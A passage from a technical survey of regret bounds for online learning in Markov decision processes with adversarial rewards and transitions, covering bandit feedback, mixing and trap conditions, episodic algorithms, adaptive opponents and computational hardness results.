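Under bandit feedback, the learner has to estimate the rewards it did not see. The standard method, importance weighting, divides an observed reward by the probability of observing it and records zero for everything else. Suppose the learner is in state R with probability 0.1 and chooses action L there with probability 0.5, so it visits this state-action pair 5% of the time. If the reward for this pair is 1, the learner records 1/0.05 = 20 on those visits and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1.

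Yu and colleagues add this method to Lazy FPL, along with occasional phases of purely random actions. They state that regret per step still vanishes with probability one, but give no rate. Their algorithm calculates the probability of visiting a state by multiplying the transition matrices of the learner's successive policies. Under bandit feedback, those policies depend on which states the learner visited, so this calculation may not give the right probability.

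Neu and colleagues solve this problem with a delay. In their algorithm, MDP-EXP3, the policy at step t uses only reward estimates from step t − N or earlier. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The learner mixes the Hedge probabilities in its current state with a small probability of a uniformly random action.
2. It acts and sees the reward for that state and action.
3. It calculates the probability of being in its current state, given everything it knew N steps ago.
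4. It uses this probability and the probability of its action to estimate the reward function.
5. It computes action values from the estimate and uses them to update the weights that will apply N steps later.

The history up to step t − N fixes the policies for the following steps up to t. Multiplying their transition matrices therefore gives the correct state probabilities, and the reward estimates are right on average.

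The delay also has to be long enough that the learner's earlier position has little effect on where it is now. Otherwise the learner might have almost no chance of visiting some states, and the estimates would be huge or undefined. Neu and colleagues set N to about τ ln T, which is 89 steps for the two rooms when T = 10,000. They also assume that every stationary policy spends at least a fraction β > 0 of its time in each state. In the two rooms, β is 0.05.

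In 2010, Neu and colleagues proved that the regret of this approach is of order T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), the first rigorous rate for the problem. Their 2014 article improves this for a slightly modified version of the algorithm to order

√(τ³TA ln A ln T / β) + τ² ln T.

The improvement comes from a more careful analysis of how fast the policy changes. An action with a tiny probability can produce a very large reward estimate, and the earlier proof used the full size of that estimate to bound the change. But an action's effect on the policy also depends on its current probability. The product of that probability and the estimated action value stays bounded however rarely the learner tries the action, so the policy changes slowly even when the estimates are very large.

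The bound has A where the full-information bound has ln A, and it gains factors of √(1/β) and √(ln T). It also applies only to long runs, because one of its conditions requires T to exceed a constant times (Aτ + τ³/A)(ln A)/β³. For the two rooms, this threshold is about 2.5 million times the constant, which Neu and colleagues do not specify. The learner also needs a lower bound on β and an upper bound on τ to set the algorithm's parameters, and Neu and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute these from the transition probabilities.

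Recent work has focused on problems divided into episodes. For these, Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, use occupancy measures to reach the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. For problems that continue without restarts, the literature review in *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) still cites Neu and colleagues on bandit feedback with known transitions. Zhao and colleagues extend this continuing setting, also with known transitions, to regret measured against policies that change over time.

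Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, describe the theory of learning without episodes as less developed than the theory of learning with them. Their average-reward bounds depend on how much randomness the MDP contains, but they assume a fixed reward function.

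## Mixing, traps and restarts: what is needed besides obliviousness

The algorithms in the previous section require every stationary policy to mix. Some such condition is unavoidable, because even an oblivious opponent can force linear regret in an MDP with a trap.

In one example, an MDP has a hallway and two rooms, A and B. The learner starts in the hallway, and its first action takes it to one of the rooms, where it stays permanently. Before the first step, the opponent picks one room to give a reward of 1 at every step. The other room and the hallway always give a reward of 0.

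Suppose the learner enters A with probability q. If A gives the reward, the policy "enter A" earns T − 1 and the learner earns q(T − 1) on average, so its expected regret is (1 − q)(T − 1). If B gives the reward, its expected regret is q(T − 1). These sum to T − 1, so on at least one of the two sequences the expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2, which is 500 for T = 1,001. Full information does not help, because the learner sees which room gives the reward only after it has chosen.

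No learner could have earned the benchmark against the opponent that always rewards the empty room. Here the loss is real, because a learner that had entered the other room would have earned 1 per step. This happens even though the rewards do not change over time. Zamir and colleagues point out that problems without restarts need a structural assumption even when the reward function is fixed.

Letting the learner wait in the hallway does not solve the problem. Suppose T = 3,000 and the opponent fixes one of two reward sequences. In the first, A gives reward throughout. In the second, A gives reward for the first 1,000 steps and B for the remaining 2,000. The sequences are identical for the first 1,000 steps, so the learner has the same probability p of having entered A by then under both. If it has not entered A, it has missed a reward of about 1,000 on the first sequence. If it has, it earns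 at most 1,000 on the second, where "enter B" earns about 2,000. Its expected regret is therefore at least about 1,000(1 − p) on the first sequence and 1,000p on the second, so it is at least about 500 on one of them.

The general reason, given in Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012), is that a learner may enter a state from which it can never reach the states with the best rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws the same conclusion for a learner that does not know how its environment works, and requires that the learner be able to recover from its mistakes.

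### Which conditions rule out traps

Bartlett and Tewari list four standard classes of MDP. "Policy" in the table means a deterministic stationary policy.

| Class | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Under every policy, the learner can get from any state to any other | The two rooms with slips |
| Unichain | Under every policy, the learner ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts | A hallway leading to the two rooms with slips |
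| Communicating | For any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second | The two rooms without slips |
| Weakly communicating | The same, except for states that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy | A hallway leading to the two rooms without slips |

The trap MDP belongs to none of these classes, because no policy leads from A to B or back.

Yu and colleagues assume uniform ergodicity, which amounts to the unichain condition plus a ban on periodic chains, such as one that alternates between two states whatever the learner does. This assumption excludes the trap because a learner that starts in A and one that starts in B never converge to the same state distribution, so no finite mixing time τ exists.

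Over a short run, a trap with a slow exit is just as harmful as one with no exit, even though its τ is finite. If the learner has a 0.001 probability of being able to leave its room at each step, it has a 90% chance of still being shut in after 100 steps. The regret bounds reflect this because they grow with τ.

Yu and colleagues call their assumption quite weak, since it allows some states that the learner never returns to, but it is strong in that it must hold for every policy, including ones that no sensible learner would use. Without slips, the two-room MDP fails the condition because a learner who follows "stay" never leaves its first room. Yet the learner can reach either room in one step, so no mistake has lasting consequences.

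### When states are only mutually reachable

In *Learning in Online MDPs*, Chandrasekaran and Tewari study communicating MDPs, where the learner can always get from any state to any other but some policies may not mix. They assume an oblivious opponent, known transition probabilities and full information. Their bounds depend on the diameter D, which is the longest expected time to get from one state to another when the learner uses the fastest policy for that journey.

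In these MDPs, a learner that switches to a good policy partway through can earn less than the policy would have earned from the start. In the earlier two-room example without slips, suppose L gives a reward of 1 on odd steps and R on even steps. A learner that starts in L and always switches rooms earns 1 at every step. If it instead adopts this policy at step 101 while in R, it is in each room on the wrong steps and never earns anything unless it first stays put for one step.

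Each time the learner changes policy, it needs some time to reach the state it would have been in had it followed the new policy all along. Chandrasekaran and Tewari limit the total delay with a follow-the-perturbed-leader algorithm that changes its policy only about √T times.

If all transitions are deterministic, the learner can plan its catching up exactly. Every deterministic policy eventually goes round a cycle of states, and the algorithm treats these cycles as the experts. When it changes cycle, it works out where the new cycle will be a fixed number of steps later and takes a path of exactly that length to the same place. The running time is polynomial in S, A and T, and the regret is at most of order

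S³g√(T ln(SA)),

where g is the period of the MDP, meaning the greatest common divisor of the lengths of its cycles. Chandrasekaran and Tewari also prove a lower bound of order √(ST ln A), so the dependence on T is the best possible.

Random transitions make it harder to arrive at the right moment. For this case, the algorithm needs one state with a "do nothing" action that lets the learner wait there. To switch to policy π, the learner does the following:

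1. It travels to the waiting state.
2. It draws a target state from the distribution that π would have a fixed number of steps later, at most 2D.
3. It waits for a while, then heads for the target, aiming to arrive after exactly that number of steps.
4. If it arrives on time, it starts following π. Otherwise it begins again.

An extra random draw after a successful attempt corrects for some targets being easier to hit than others. When the procedure ends, the learner's state has exactly the same distribution as if the learner had followed π from the start.

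The waiting state ensures that attempts succeed often enough. The fastest policy reaches the target in D steps or fewer on average, so it arrives within 2D steps with probability at least ½. For some number of steps up to 2D, it therefore arrives after exactly that many steps with probability at least 1/(4D). The learner waits first so that an attempt of this length ends at the right moment. About 4D attempts of order D steps each are enough, and Chandrasekaran and Tewari bound the loss from a switch by 48D². The total regret is then of order D²√(TS ln A).

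However, the algorithm is impractical because it adds separate noise to each of the A^S deterministic policies, so its running time grows exponentially with S. The bound is also informative only for very long runs. With D = 10, even if the unspecified constant in the number of switches is 1, the catching-up term stays above T until T exceeds about five billion.

Finding the best stationary policy in hindsight is difficult in a communicating MDP. When policies mix, the learner can average the rewards over time and solve an ordinary MDP. Without mixing, the order of the rewards matters, as the "switch" example shows, and Chandrasekaran and Tewari know of no efficient method. They give an algorithm that is efficient if it can call an oracle, an outside procedure that finds this policy. The algorithm also requires a random starting state, with each state having probability at least α, and its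 regret grows like √(T/α).

Bandit feedback makes the regret itself larger. The learner has to try other policies to find out what they earn, and now each trial costs it time to catch up. In the table from Chandrasekaran and Tewari, this combination is the only one for which √T is out of reach:

| Structure of the MDP | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No states | √T | √T |
| Every policy mixes | √T | √T |
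| Communicating | √T | T^(2/3) |

The lower bound of order T^(2/3) comes from bandit problems in which the learner is penalized each time it changes its action, and it holds even when transitions are deterministic. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback* (Dai, Luo and Chen, 2022) matches its dependence on T for random transitions, with regret of order A^(1/3)(SDT)^(2/3), using the same catching-up procedure and waiting state. That algorithm also needs exponential time. A faster version, which relies on a planning oracle, has regret of order A^(1/2)(SD)^(2/3)T^(5/6).

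None of this removes the need for an oblivious opponent. The two rooms without slips form a communicating MDP, but an opponent that rewards only the empty room still causes regret of at least (T − 1)/2.

### Starting again every episode

Restarts are a simpler way out of traps. In an episodic MDP, the learner returns to the same starting state after every H steps, so a mistake adds at most H to its regret. With restarts, the trap MDP becomes an experts problem with two actions, "enter A" and "enter B", and the learner can correct its choice in the next episode.

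Restarts also remove the need for mixing, because each policy earns its full expected reward from the first episode in which the learner uses it. With q^π(s, a) for the occupancy measure of policy π, here its probability of visiting the pair (s, a) during an episode, the expected reward in episode k is

V_k(π) = Σ r_k(s, a) q^π(s, a).

Papers on this setting usually treat the same situation at two different steps as two states, so each state occurs at most once per episode and S is at least H. The expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this to turn each episode into one round of online linear optimisation, in which the learner picks an occupancy measure and the opponent picks a reward function.

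Zimin and Neu solved this problem for known transitions in 2013 by applying occupancy-measure methods to episodes. Their algorithm's regret is of order H√(K ln(SA)) under full information and √(HSAK) under bandit feedback, up to logarithms. Both rates are essentially the best possible.

### An opponent that reacts between episodes

An opponent can adapt between episodes, seeing everything the learner did in episodes 1 to k − 1 before it sets the reward function r_k for the whole of episode k. This adaptivity does no harm when the learner has full information and knows the transition probabilities.

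Let q_k be the occupancy measure of the learner's policy in episode k. The regret bound for online linear optimisation applies to every list of reward functions r_1, …, r_K and every comparison policy π:

Σ_k Σ r_k(s, a) q^π(s, a) − Σ_k Σ r_k(s, a) q_k(s, a) ≤ B.

As in the experts problem, q_k depends only on earlier reward functions, so the inequality also holds when the opponent builds the list in response to the learner's trajectories. The second sum is still the learner's expected reward, because the opponent fixes r_k before the learner makes any random draws in episode k. Because of the restart, earlier draws don't affect where the learner goes, unlike in a continuing MDP.

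In an episodic version of the two-room game without slips, each episode has two steps. The learner starts in a hallway, chooses a room, and receives that room's reward at the second step. The opponent puts a reward of 1 in the room the learner did not choose in the previous episode. Hedge, with the two rooms as its actions, has an expected regret of at most √(K ln 2 / 2) over K episodes, which is about 19 for 1,000 episodes.

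If the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, its policy depends on past trajectories even under full information. The inequality for fixed lists is then not enough, and the proof must explicitly account for the opponent's reactions.

### The same opponent under bandit feedback

Bandit feedback creates a similar difficulty, because the learner's policy depends on which rewards it happened to see. But the opponent fixes r_k before the episode begins, so the learner's reward estimates can still be right on average given the past. This is enough to bound the expected regret against any policy chosen in advance.

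Regret is measured against the best policy in hindsight. When the opponent reacts, the learner's random draws affect both which policy turns out best and the error in the learner's estimates. A policy may therefore turn out best in exactly those runs where the learner underestimated its value. A bound on the average regret against each policy separately does not rule this out.

The standard way to get guarantees against an adaptive opponent is to prove a bound that holds with high probability for all policies at once, according to *Bias no more* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2020). The paper also warns that an algorithm can perform well on average and still have bad runs. For example, Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, has nearly optimal expected regret, but with constant probability its regret is linear.

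Jin and colleagues prove a bound of the required kind. Their opponent may base each episode's losses on everything that happened in earlier episodes, the learner sees only the losses on its own path, and it does not know the transition probabilities. (A loss is 1 minus the reward.) With probability at least 1 − 9δ, the regret is of order

HS√(AK ln(KSA/δ)).

So the learner's regret per episode still vanishes against an opponent that reacts between episodes.

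Lee and colleagues prove a bound for the same setting that is smaller when some policy does very well. If the best policy has total loss L*, the regret is with high probability at most of order

S√(HAL* ln(1/δ)) + S⁵A² ln²(1/δ),

up to further logarithms. Since L* is at most HK, the first term is never larger than HS√(AK), apart from logarithms. If the best policy misses only 1% of the available reward, it is ten times smaller.

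The algorithm achieves this by slightly raising the learning rate for a state-action pair whenever its probability of visiting that pair becomes very low. This lets it recover quickly if the pair later turns out to be good.

The second term is a serious practical limitation. With S = 100 and A = 10, it is at least 10^12, so for H = 10 the bound is uninformative until K exceeds 10^11. Lee and colleagues note that the proof by Jin and colleagues contains a term of the same size that is missing from the published rate.

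The later paper *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* also uses an adaptive opponent that chooses the reward function before each episode begins.

### An opponent that reacts within an episode

All these results require the opponent to fix the reward function before the episode starts. Suppose that in the two-step game the opponent can wait until the learner has named a room, then put the reward of 1 in the other room. The learner earns 0 in every episode. On the resulting list of rewards, "always name L" and "always name R" together earn 1 per episode, so, as in the two-room proof, the better of them earns at least half the total, which is 500 over 1,000 episodes.

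The regret is therefore at least K/2, compared with at most 19 against the opponent that had to choose before the episode. Restarting does not help, because the opponent sees the draw and acts on it before the restart.

For example, a shop that sells perishable goods and starts every Monday with the same stock can still have low regret when a rival bases its prices on what the shop did in earlier weeks, provided the rival sets them for the whole week on Monday morning. This guarantee no longer applies if the rival changes its prices on Wednesday after looking at the shop's shelves.

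The restart also has to erase the effects of the learner's earlier actions. Jin and colleagues say their results extend easily to an opponent that picks a different starting state for each episode. A shop whose unsold stock carries over to Monday could try to apply this extension by treating the opening stock as the opponent's choice. But the comparison policy would then start each week with the stock the manager left, not the stock its own orders would have left, so the regret would omit any advantage of those orders that lasts beyond the week.

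### Learning the transition probabilities as well

When the transitions are fixed but unknown, the learner has to estimate them from its own trajectories. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, UOB-REPS, works as follows:

1. It counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state.
2. From these counts it calculates a range of plausible values for every transition probability, and it recalculates the ranges whenever one of the counts has doubled.
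3. It chooses an occupancy measure that is possible under some plausible transition probabilities, has low estimated loss, and is not too far from the previous choice.
4. After the episode, it estimates the loss of each pair it visited by dividing the observed loss by the highest plausible probability of visiting that pair, plus a small constant.

The last step tends to underestimate losses, especially for pairs that the learner knows little about, which encourages the learner to try them. An earlier algorithm by Rosenberg and Mansour divided by the estimated probability itself, which could be too high or too low, and they could prove only a regret bound of order K^(3/4) for it.

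No algorithm can achieve regret below order H√(SAK) here. Zhang (2026) explains in *B²OMD* that this lower bound applies even under full information, because the hard cases share one fixed loss function and differ only in their transition probabilities, which the learner cannot infer from the losses.

For years, the best upper bounds exceeded this by a factor of √S or by some power of H. The factor of √S came from estimating the whole distribution of the next state. After N visits to a state-action pair with m possible next states, the total error in that distribution is of order √(m/N). The average of one fixed value function over the next state is easier to estimate, with an error of order 1/√N times the function's range. When rewards are fixed, a learner can concentrate on the optimal policy's value function. Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour explain in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware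 Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026) that this does not work when rewards change, because the learner's policy need not be close to the best one in any particular episode.

Several groups made progress with policy optimisation, which runs a separate Hedge-like update in every state, much as MDP-E does. Luo and colleagues used it under bandit feedback in 2021. Tiapkin and colleagues later removed the extra √S under full information, and Kulkarni and colleagues did so under bandit feedback in 2026, but both bounds have a higher power of H. Schlisselberg and colleagues reduced that power under full information by adding an exploration bonus and measuring how much action values vary, not just how large they can be.

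In November 2026, Li and Tsuchiya proved a high-probability regret bound of H√(SAK), up to logarithmic factors, under bandit feedback. Zhang proved the same rate for expected regret that month, using an algorithm that keeps each policy for a block of episodes.

The table gives the main bounds without constants, logarithms or terms that grow more slowly with K. The earliest entry is from Neu, György and Szepesvári, who introduced the problem with unknown transitions in 2012. The last column gives each bound per episode for H = 10, S = 100, A = 10 and a million episodes. The total reward in an episode is at most 10, so values of 10 or more are uninformative.

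| Feedback | Result | Regret of order | Example, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | Neu, György and Szepesvári | HSA√K | 10 |
| Full information | Rosenberg and Mansour | HS√(AK) | 3.2 |
| Full information | Tiapkin and colleagues | H³√(SAK) | 32 |
| Full information | Schlisselberg and colleagues | H^(3/2)√(SAK) | 1.0 |
| Bandit | Rosenberg and Mansour | H^(3/2)SA^(1/4)K^(3/4) | 178 |
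| Bandit | Jin and colleagues | HS√(AK) | 3.2 |
| Bandit | Luo and colleagues | H²S√(AK) | 32 |
| Bandit | Kulkarni and colleagues | H^(5/2)√(SAK) | 10 |
| Bandit | Li and Tsuchiya; Zhang | H√(SAK) | 0.32 |
| Either | Lower bound | H√(SAK) | 0.32 |

A learner with full information can ignore the extra observations, so the new bandit bounds also determine the rate under full information. Full information reduces the rate from √(HSAK) to H√K when the transitions are known, but changes it only by logarithmic factors when they are unknown.

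Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm avoids the factor of √S by estimating how much loss the errors in its estimated transitions cause, and adding that estimate to the losses it minimises. It makes the estimate by comparing the value of the state the learner reached with the value that the estimated transitions predicted.

The other change replaces the division by a visit probability. Suppose the learner visited a pair that its policy reaches with unknown probability q, and observed loss ℓ there. The algorithm counts this loss in small portions over later episodes. The first portion is ℓ/c for some large number c, and each one is smaller than the last by a factor of about 1 − q/c. The portions add up to

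(ℓ/c) × (c/q) = ℓ/q,

which is the estimate that division would have given. The learner doesn't need to know q, because it can use each later trajectory to estimate how much to reduce the next portion.

The new rate describes very long runs. The full bound of Li and Tsuchiya includes an additional term of order

H²S³A² max(SA, H²) ln(SA/δ).

For the example in the table and δ = 1%, this is about 10^14, even if the constant in front is 1. The whole bound is therefore uninformative until K exceeds about ten trillion episodes. The result establishes how regret must grow in the long run, but it gives no useful guarantee for a problem of this size over a million episodes.

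Li and Tsuchiya, Zhang, and Schlisselberg and colleagues all assume an oblivious opponent. High-probability bounds often extend to an opponent that reacts between episodes, but Li and Tsuchiya state theirs only for losses fixed in advance. The smallest bandit bound in the table that explicitly allows such reactions is HS√(AK), from Jin and colleagues.

All of these algorithms also need the transition probabilities to stay the same, since otherwise counts from earlier episodes may be of little use in the current one. Jin and colleagues remark that their regret bound holds however much the losses change, but that their algorithm cannot handle changing transitions.

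## When the transition probabilities change too

An opponent that controls the transition probabilities can decide whether an action leads to a high-reward or a low-reward state. If it can also react to the learner, it forces linear regret even when the reward function never changes.

Suppose each round has three steps. The learner starts in a hallway and chooses room L or R, which it always reaches. It then moves to one of two final states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and returns to the hallway. Nothing else gives a reward. The opponent sees which room the learner is in and makes that room lead to the state with reward 0 and the other room lead to the state with reward 1. The learner therefore gets 0 in every round. Under the same sequence of transitions, exactly one of the policies "always choose L" and "always choose R" would get reward 1 in each round. Over 1,000 rounds,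 the two policies' rewards would total 1,000, so the better one would get at least 500, and the learner's regret is at least 500.

As in the two-room proof, the opponent can cause this regret because it sees the learner's draw before deciding what that draw is worth. If it had to fix the transitions before each round started, Hedge would again keep the regret to at most 19.

The chain in this example is periodic, but regret can also grow linearly when every policy mixes. Take the two-room MDP with slips and add a lamp, so that a state consists of a room and whether the lamp is on. The learner earns 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. At each step the opponent picks a room. The lamp is on at the next step with probability 0.95 if the learner is now in that room, and 0.05 otherwise. Whatever rooms the opponent picks, every stationary policy mixes with τ of about 9.5, as before. If the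 opponent always picks the room the learner is not in, the learner earns an average of 0.05 per step. From the third step on, the expected rewards of "always L" and "always R" add up to 1 at each step, so the better of the two averages at least 0.5. Regret is therefore at least 0.45(T − 2), which is 450 for T = 1,002.

### Why the earlier methods stop working

An oblivious opponent cannot do this, but the algorithms for fixed transitions can still fail against it.

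Those algorithms rely on each policy having a single occupancy measure. Schlisselberg and colleagues, in their paper on partially adversarial transitions, explain that this is no longer true when the transitions change. For example, if room L leads to the paying state in odd rounds and room R does in even rounds, the policy "always name L" visits the paying state in every odd round but no even round. The set of occupancy measures available to the learner also changes from round to round, so it is unclear what an algorithm such as MDP-RFTL should optimise over.

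MDP-E has a related problem, because its proof relies on the comparison policy visiting each state at a rate that stays constant over time. Suppose that in state s some action is better than the learner's choice by 0.5 at odd steps and worse by 0.5 at even steps. The regret in s is zero overall. But if the changing transitions bring the comparison policy to s only at odd steps, it gains 0.5 over the learner's choice on every visit.

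Learning the average transition probabilities does not help because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a policy's average occupancy measure is not its occupancy measure under the average transitions. Suppose that in odd episodes the first move leads to room L, and L leads to the state with reward 1. In even episodes the first move leads to room R, and R leads to that state. In each episode, the other room leads to the state with reward 0. Every policy then receives a reward of 1 in every episode. Under the average transitions, the first move leads to each room with probability ½, and each room leads to the state with reward 1 with probability ½, so the expected reward is only ½.

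### Low regret under full information

*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) avoids these problems by treating whole policies as experts. It assumes that the opponent is oblivious, that the learner sees the complete reward function r_t and transition probabilities P_t after each step, and that one mixing time τ holds for every deterministic policy under all the transition probabilities the opponent may use.

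With N comparison policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It gives every policy weight 1 and draws one at random.
2. It follows the current policy for a step, then sees r_t and P_t.
3. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward at this step of someone who had followed that policy from the beginning, under the transitions that occurred.
4. It multiplies the policy's weight by (1 − η) raised to the power of 1 minus that expected reward.
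5. It keeps the current policy with probability equal to that policy's new weight divided by its old one. Otherwise it draws a new policy in proportion to the weights.

The calculation in step 3 uses each policy's own path and needs no stationary distribution. In step 5, the learner redraws its policy with probability at most η, which is of order √(ln N / T), so it rarely changes policy. After a change, the learner's state distribution differs from what it would have been had the learner followed the new policy from the start. But both distributions now evolve under the same policy and transitions, so the difference shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/τ) per step, even while the transitions keep changing.

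The expected regret is at most

(4 + 2τ²)√(T ln N) + ln N.

There are A^S deterministic policies, so including all of them makes ln N equal to S ln A. For an MDP the size of the two-room example, with τ = 9.5 and a million steps, the regret bound is 0.22 per step, compared with 0.086 for MDP-E when the transitions are fixed.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because the best stationary policy may now be randomised. In the earlier example that started in L, with a reward in L at step 2 and in R at step 3, a randomised policy earned 0.18 more than any deterministic one. With fixed, mixing transitions, such an advantage is bounded over the whole run. But if every third transition takes the learner back to L, the same three steps repeat forever, and the randomised policy gains another 0.18 over any deterministic one each time. Using a fine grid of randomised policies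 as the experts solves this problem, but the regret is then of order τ²√(TSA ln(AT)).

Episodes make things simpler. From here on, S counts the states available at each step of an episode, so a deterministic Markov policy consists of HS choices and there are A^(HS) such policies. Randomising brings no advantage, because each state can occur at most once at a given step of an episode. Mixing is unnecessary too, and Hedge over these policies has regret of at most

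H√(HSK ln A / 2).

For S = A = 2 and H = 10, there are about a million policies and the regret bound is 26√K, or 0.026 per episode after a million episodes. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of this bound, √(H³SK ln A).

### Why an efficient algorithm is unlikely

A million weights are manageable, but S = 10 would require 2^100. When the transitions are fixed, MDP-E avoids this by running a small experts algorithm in each state. Even-Dar and colleagues claimed in 2004 that nothing similar could work for changing transitions unless P = NP.

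Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₇". Each variable becomes a state where the learner chooses "true" or "false". The opponent repeatedly draws a random clause, leads the learner through the variables in order, and gives a reward of 1 when an action satisfies the clause. A deterministic stationary policy is then a truth assignment, and its average reward is proportional to the number of clauses it satisfies. Approximating the maximum number of satisfied clauses within a factor better than 7/8 is NP-hard, so finding a nearly optimal policy in hindsight is also NP-hard.

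But an online learner does not have to find that policy. In an early version of the 2013 paper, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári noted that the proof assumes the learner fixes a whole deterministic policy before seeing its state, although it only has to choose one action at a time. This gap is serious because the learner in this model sees P_t and r_t after every step. After failing to satisfy the first two parts of a clause, it may recognise the clause from earlier rounds and know how to satisfy the third. It could then earn more than any truth assignment without solving the formula. According to the published version of the 2013 paper, the hardness claim has since been retracted.

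The argument does work if the learner sees the transitions only at the end of each episode. Until the learner satisfies the current clause, it observes the same thing whichever clause the opponent has drawn, so the actions it would take while the clause is unsatisfied define one truth assignment. If the formula is satisfiable, the best policy earns 1 in every episode, so a learner with low regret must eventually satisfy a random clause with probability so close to 1 that some of the assignments it draws satisfy every clause.

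Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, also use 3-SAT to prove a hardness result of this kind. Markov games are also called stochastic games. When the second player picks a policy for each episode, the learner in effect faces an MDP that changes between episodes. Liu and colleagues show that no algorithm running in time polynomial in S, A, H and K can have regret of order K^(1−c) times a polynomial in S, A and H, for any c > 0, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent draws its policy at random from a known list of about H policies and reveals its choice after each episode.

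A learner that saw the transitions before the episode could read off the clause, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a different construction for that case, based on learning parity with noise. In the parity problem, the learner sees bits x₁, …, x_n and predicts another bit y. It competes with rules that each look at a fixed subset of positions and predict 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1. The problem is notoriously hard when even the best such rule makes mistakes. The fastest method that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues cite takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and cryptographers have designed protocols that rely on the problem's presumed difficulty.

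Each parity example becomes an episode with two lanes, a and b:

1. The learner starts in lane a.
2. At position i, it may change lanes if x_i = 1 and has to keep its lane if x_i = 0.
3. At the end, lane a costs y and lane b costs 1 − y.

Ending in lane a amounts to predicting 0, and ending in lane b to predicting 1, so the learner's loss is 1 exactly when it predicts wrongly. Every parity rule has a matching policy that makes the same predictions by changing lanes, whenever it can, at the positions in the rule's subset. With the subset {1, 3} and the bits (1, 1, 0), this policy changes lanes at position 1, keeps its lane at position 2 and cannot change at position 3. It ends in lane b and so predicts 1, the parity of the first and third bits. An efficient algorithm with low regret on these episodes would therefore learn noisy parities efficiently.

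The opponent in this construction is oblivious, and the learner has full information about past episodes. The problem is hard because the transitions and the losses both change. If each connection keeps a fixed expected loss and only the available connections change, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret is of order n³√K on networks of n nodes, even against the best path in each episode. This algorithm requires the learner to see the network before choosing a path.

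They also claim an efficient algorithm for the case where the opponent uses only m different networks, with regret of order m√K, even if the learner sees each network only afterwards. This appears to conflict with the 3-SAT argument, since a formula with m clauses needs only m networks. The weak point is probably the running time. The algorithm's choice at a node depends on what it observed earlier in the episode, but it calculates only one value per node, as if the route there made no difference. Calculating a value for every possible route could take exponential time.

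### When the learner sees only its own path

If the transition probabilities stay hidden even after the episode, unlimited computing power cannot guarantee low regret. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* with an MDP that works like a combination lock.

The lock has a secret code of H binary digits. Each step has two states, labelled 0 and 1, one of which is on track. In that state, the correct action leads to the next on-track state, and the wrong action takes the learner off track for the rest of the episode. A reward at the end is slightly more likely if the learner is still on track.

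If the same states were on track in every episode, the learner could work out the code one digit at a time by watching where each action led. To prevent this, the opponent randomly chooses which of the two states is on track for every step of every episode. The labels the learner sees are then like fair coin flips, whatever it does, and only the final reward carries information about the code.

Yet one fixed policy opens the lock in every episode. The correct action is the code digit if the on-track state has label 0, and the opposite digit if it has label 1. The policy applies this rule in every state, so it requires no information about which state is on track, and once it is on track it stays there.

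The learner therefore has to find one code among 2^H by trying complete codes, as in a bandit problem with 2^H actions. Its regret is at least of order

min{√(2^H K), K}.

There are 1,024 codes when H = 10 and more than a billion when H = 30. With H = 30, regret grows linearly until the number of episodes is on the order of a billion, even though the opponent is oblivious to the learner.

Liu and colleagues show that the problem remains in a Markov game even when the learner sees the second player's actions. In their example, the opponent draws one of H unknown Markov policies at random in each episode, and the regret is at least of order min{K, 2^H}/H. Such an opponent can simulate an MDP with a hidden variable that affects the transitions throughout the episode, and such MDPs were already known to require exponentially many episodes.

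Schlisselberg and colleagues extend the lock to A possible actions per digit and more states, and give an algorithm that matches the resulting lower bound up to logarithms and powers of H. Their rate involves A^H, the number of action sequences, rather than A^(HS), the much larger number of policies, because the learner finds out from one episode what any policy taking the same H actions would have earned.

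They also separate the effect of hidden rewards from the effect of hidden transitions. The table gives regret against the best Markov policy when rewards and transitions both change arbitrarily.

| Rewards the learner sees | Transitions the learner sees | Regret of order |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | √(H³SK ln A) |
| Those on its path | All | between √(H³SAK) and √(H³S²AK ln A) |
| All | Those on its path | at least √(A^(H−1)SK) |
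| Those on its path | Those on its path | √(A^H SK) |

The regret is exponential in H only when the transitions stay hidden from the learner. A learner that sees them afterwards can calculate how likely it was to visit each state and action, and use this to estimate the rewards it missed.

Schlisselberg and colleagues add that, where the learner sees all the transitions, the lower bounds hold even if it knows them in advance. This is correct for their construction with hidden rewards. But in the full-information construction, the transition probabilities encode which actions are good, so a learner that knew them in advance could take a good action. Encoding the good actions in the rewards instead would fix the argument when there are enough states.

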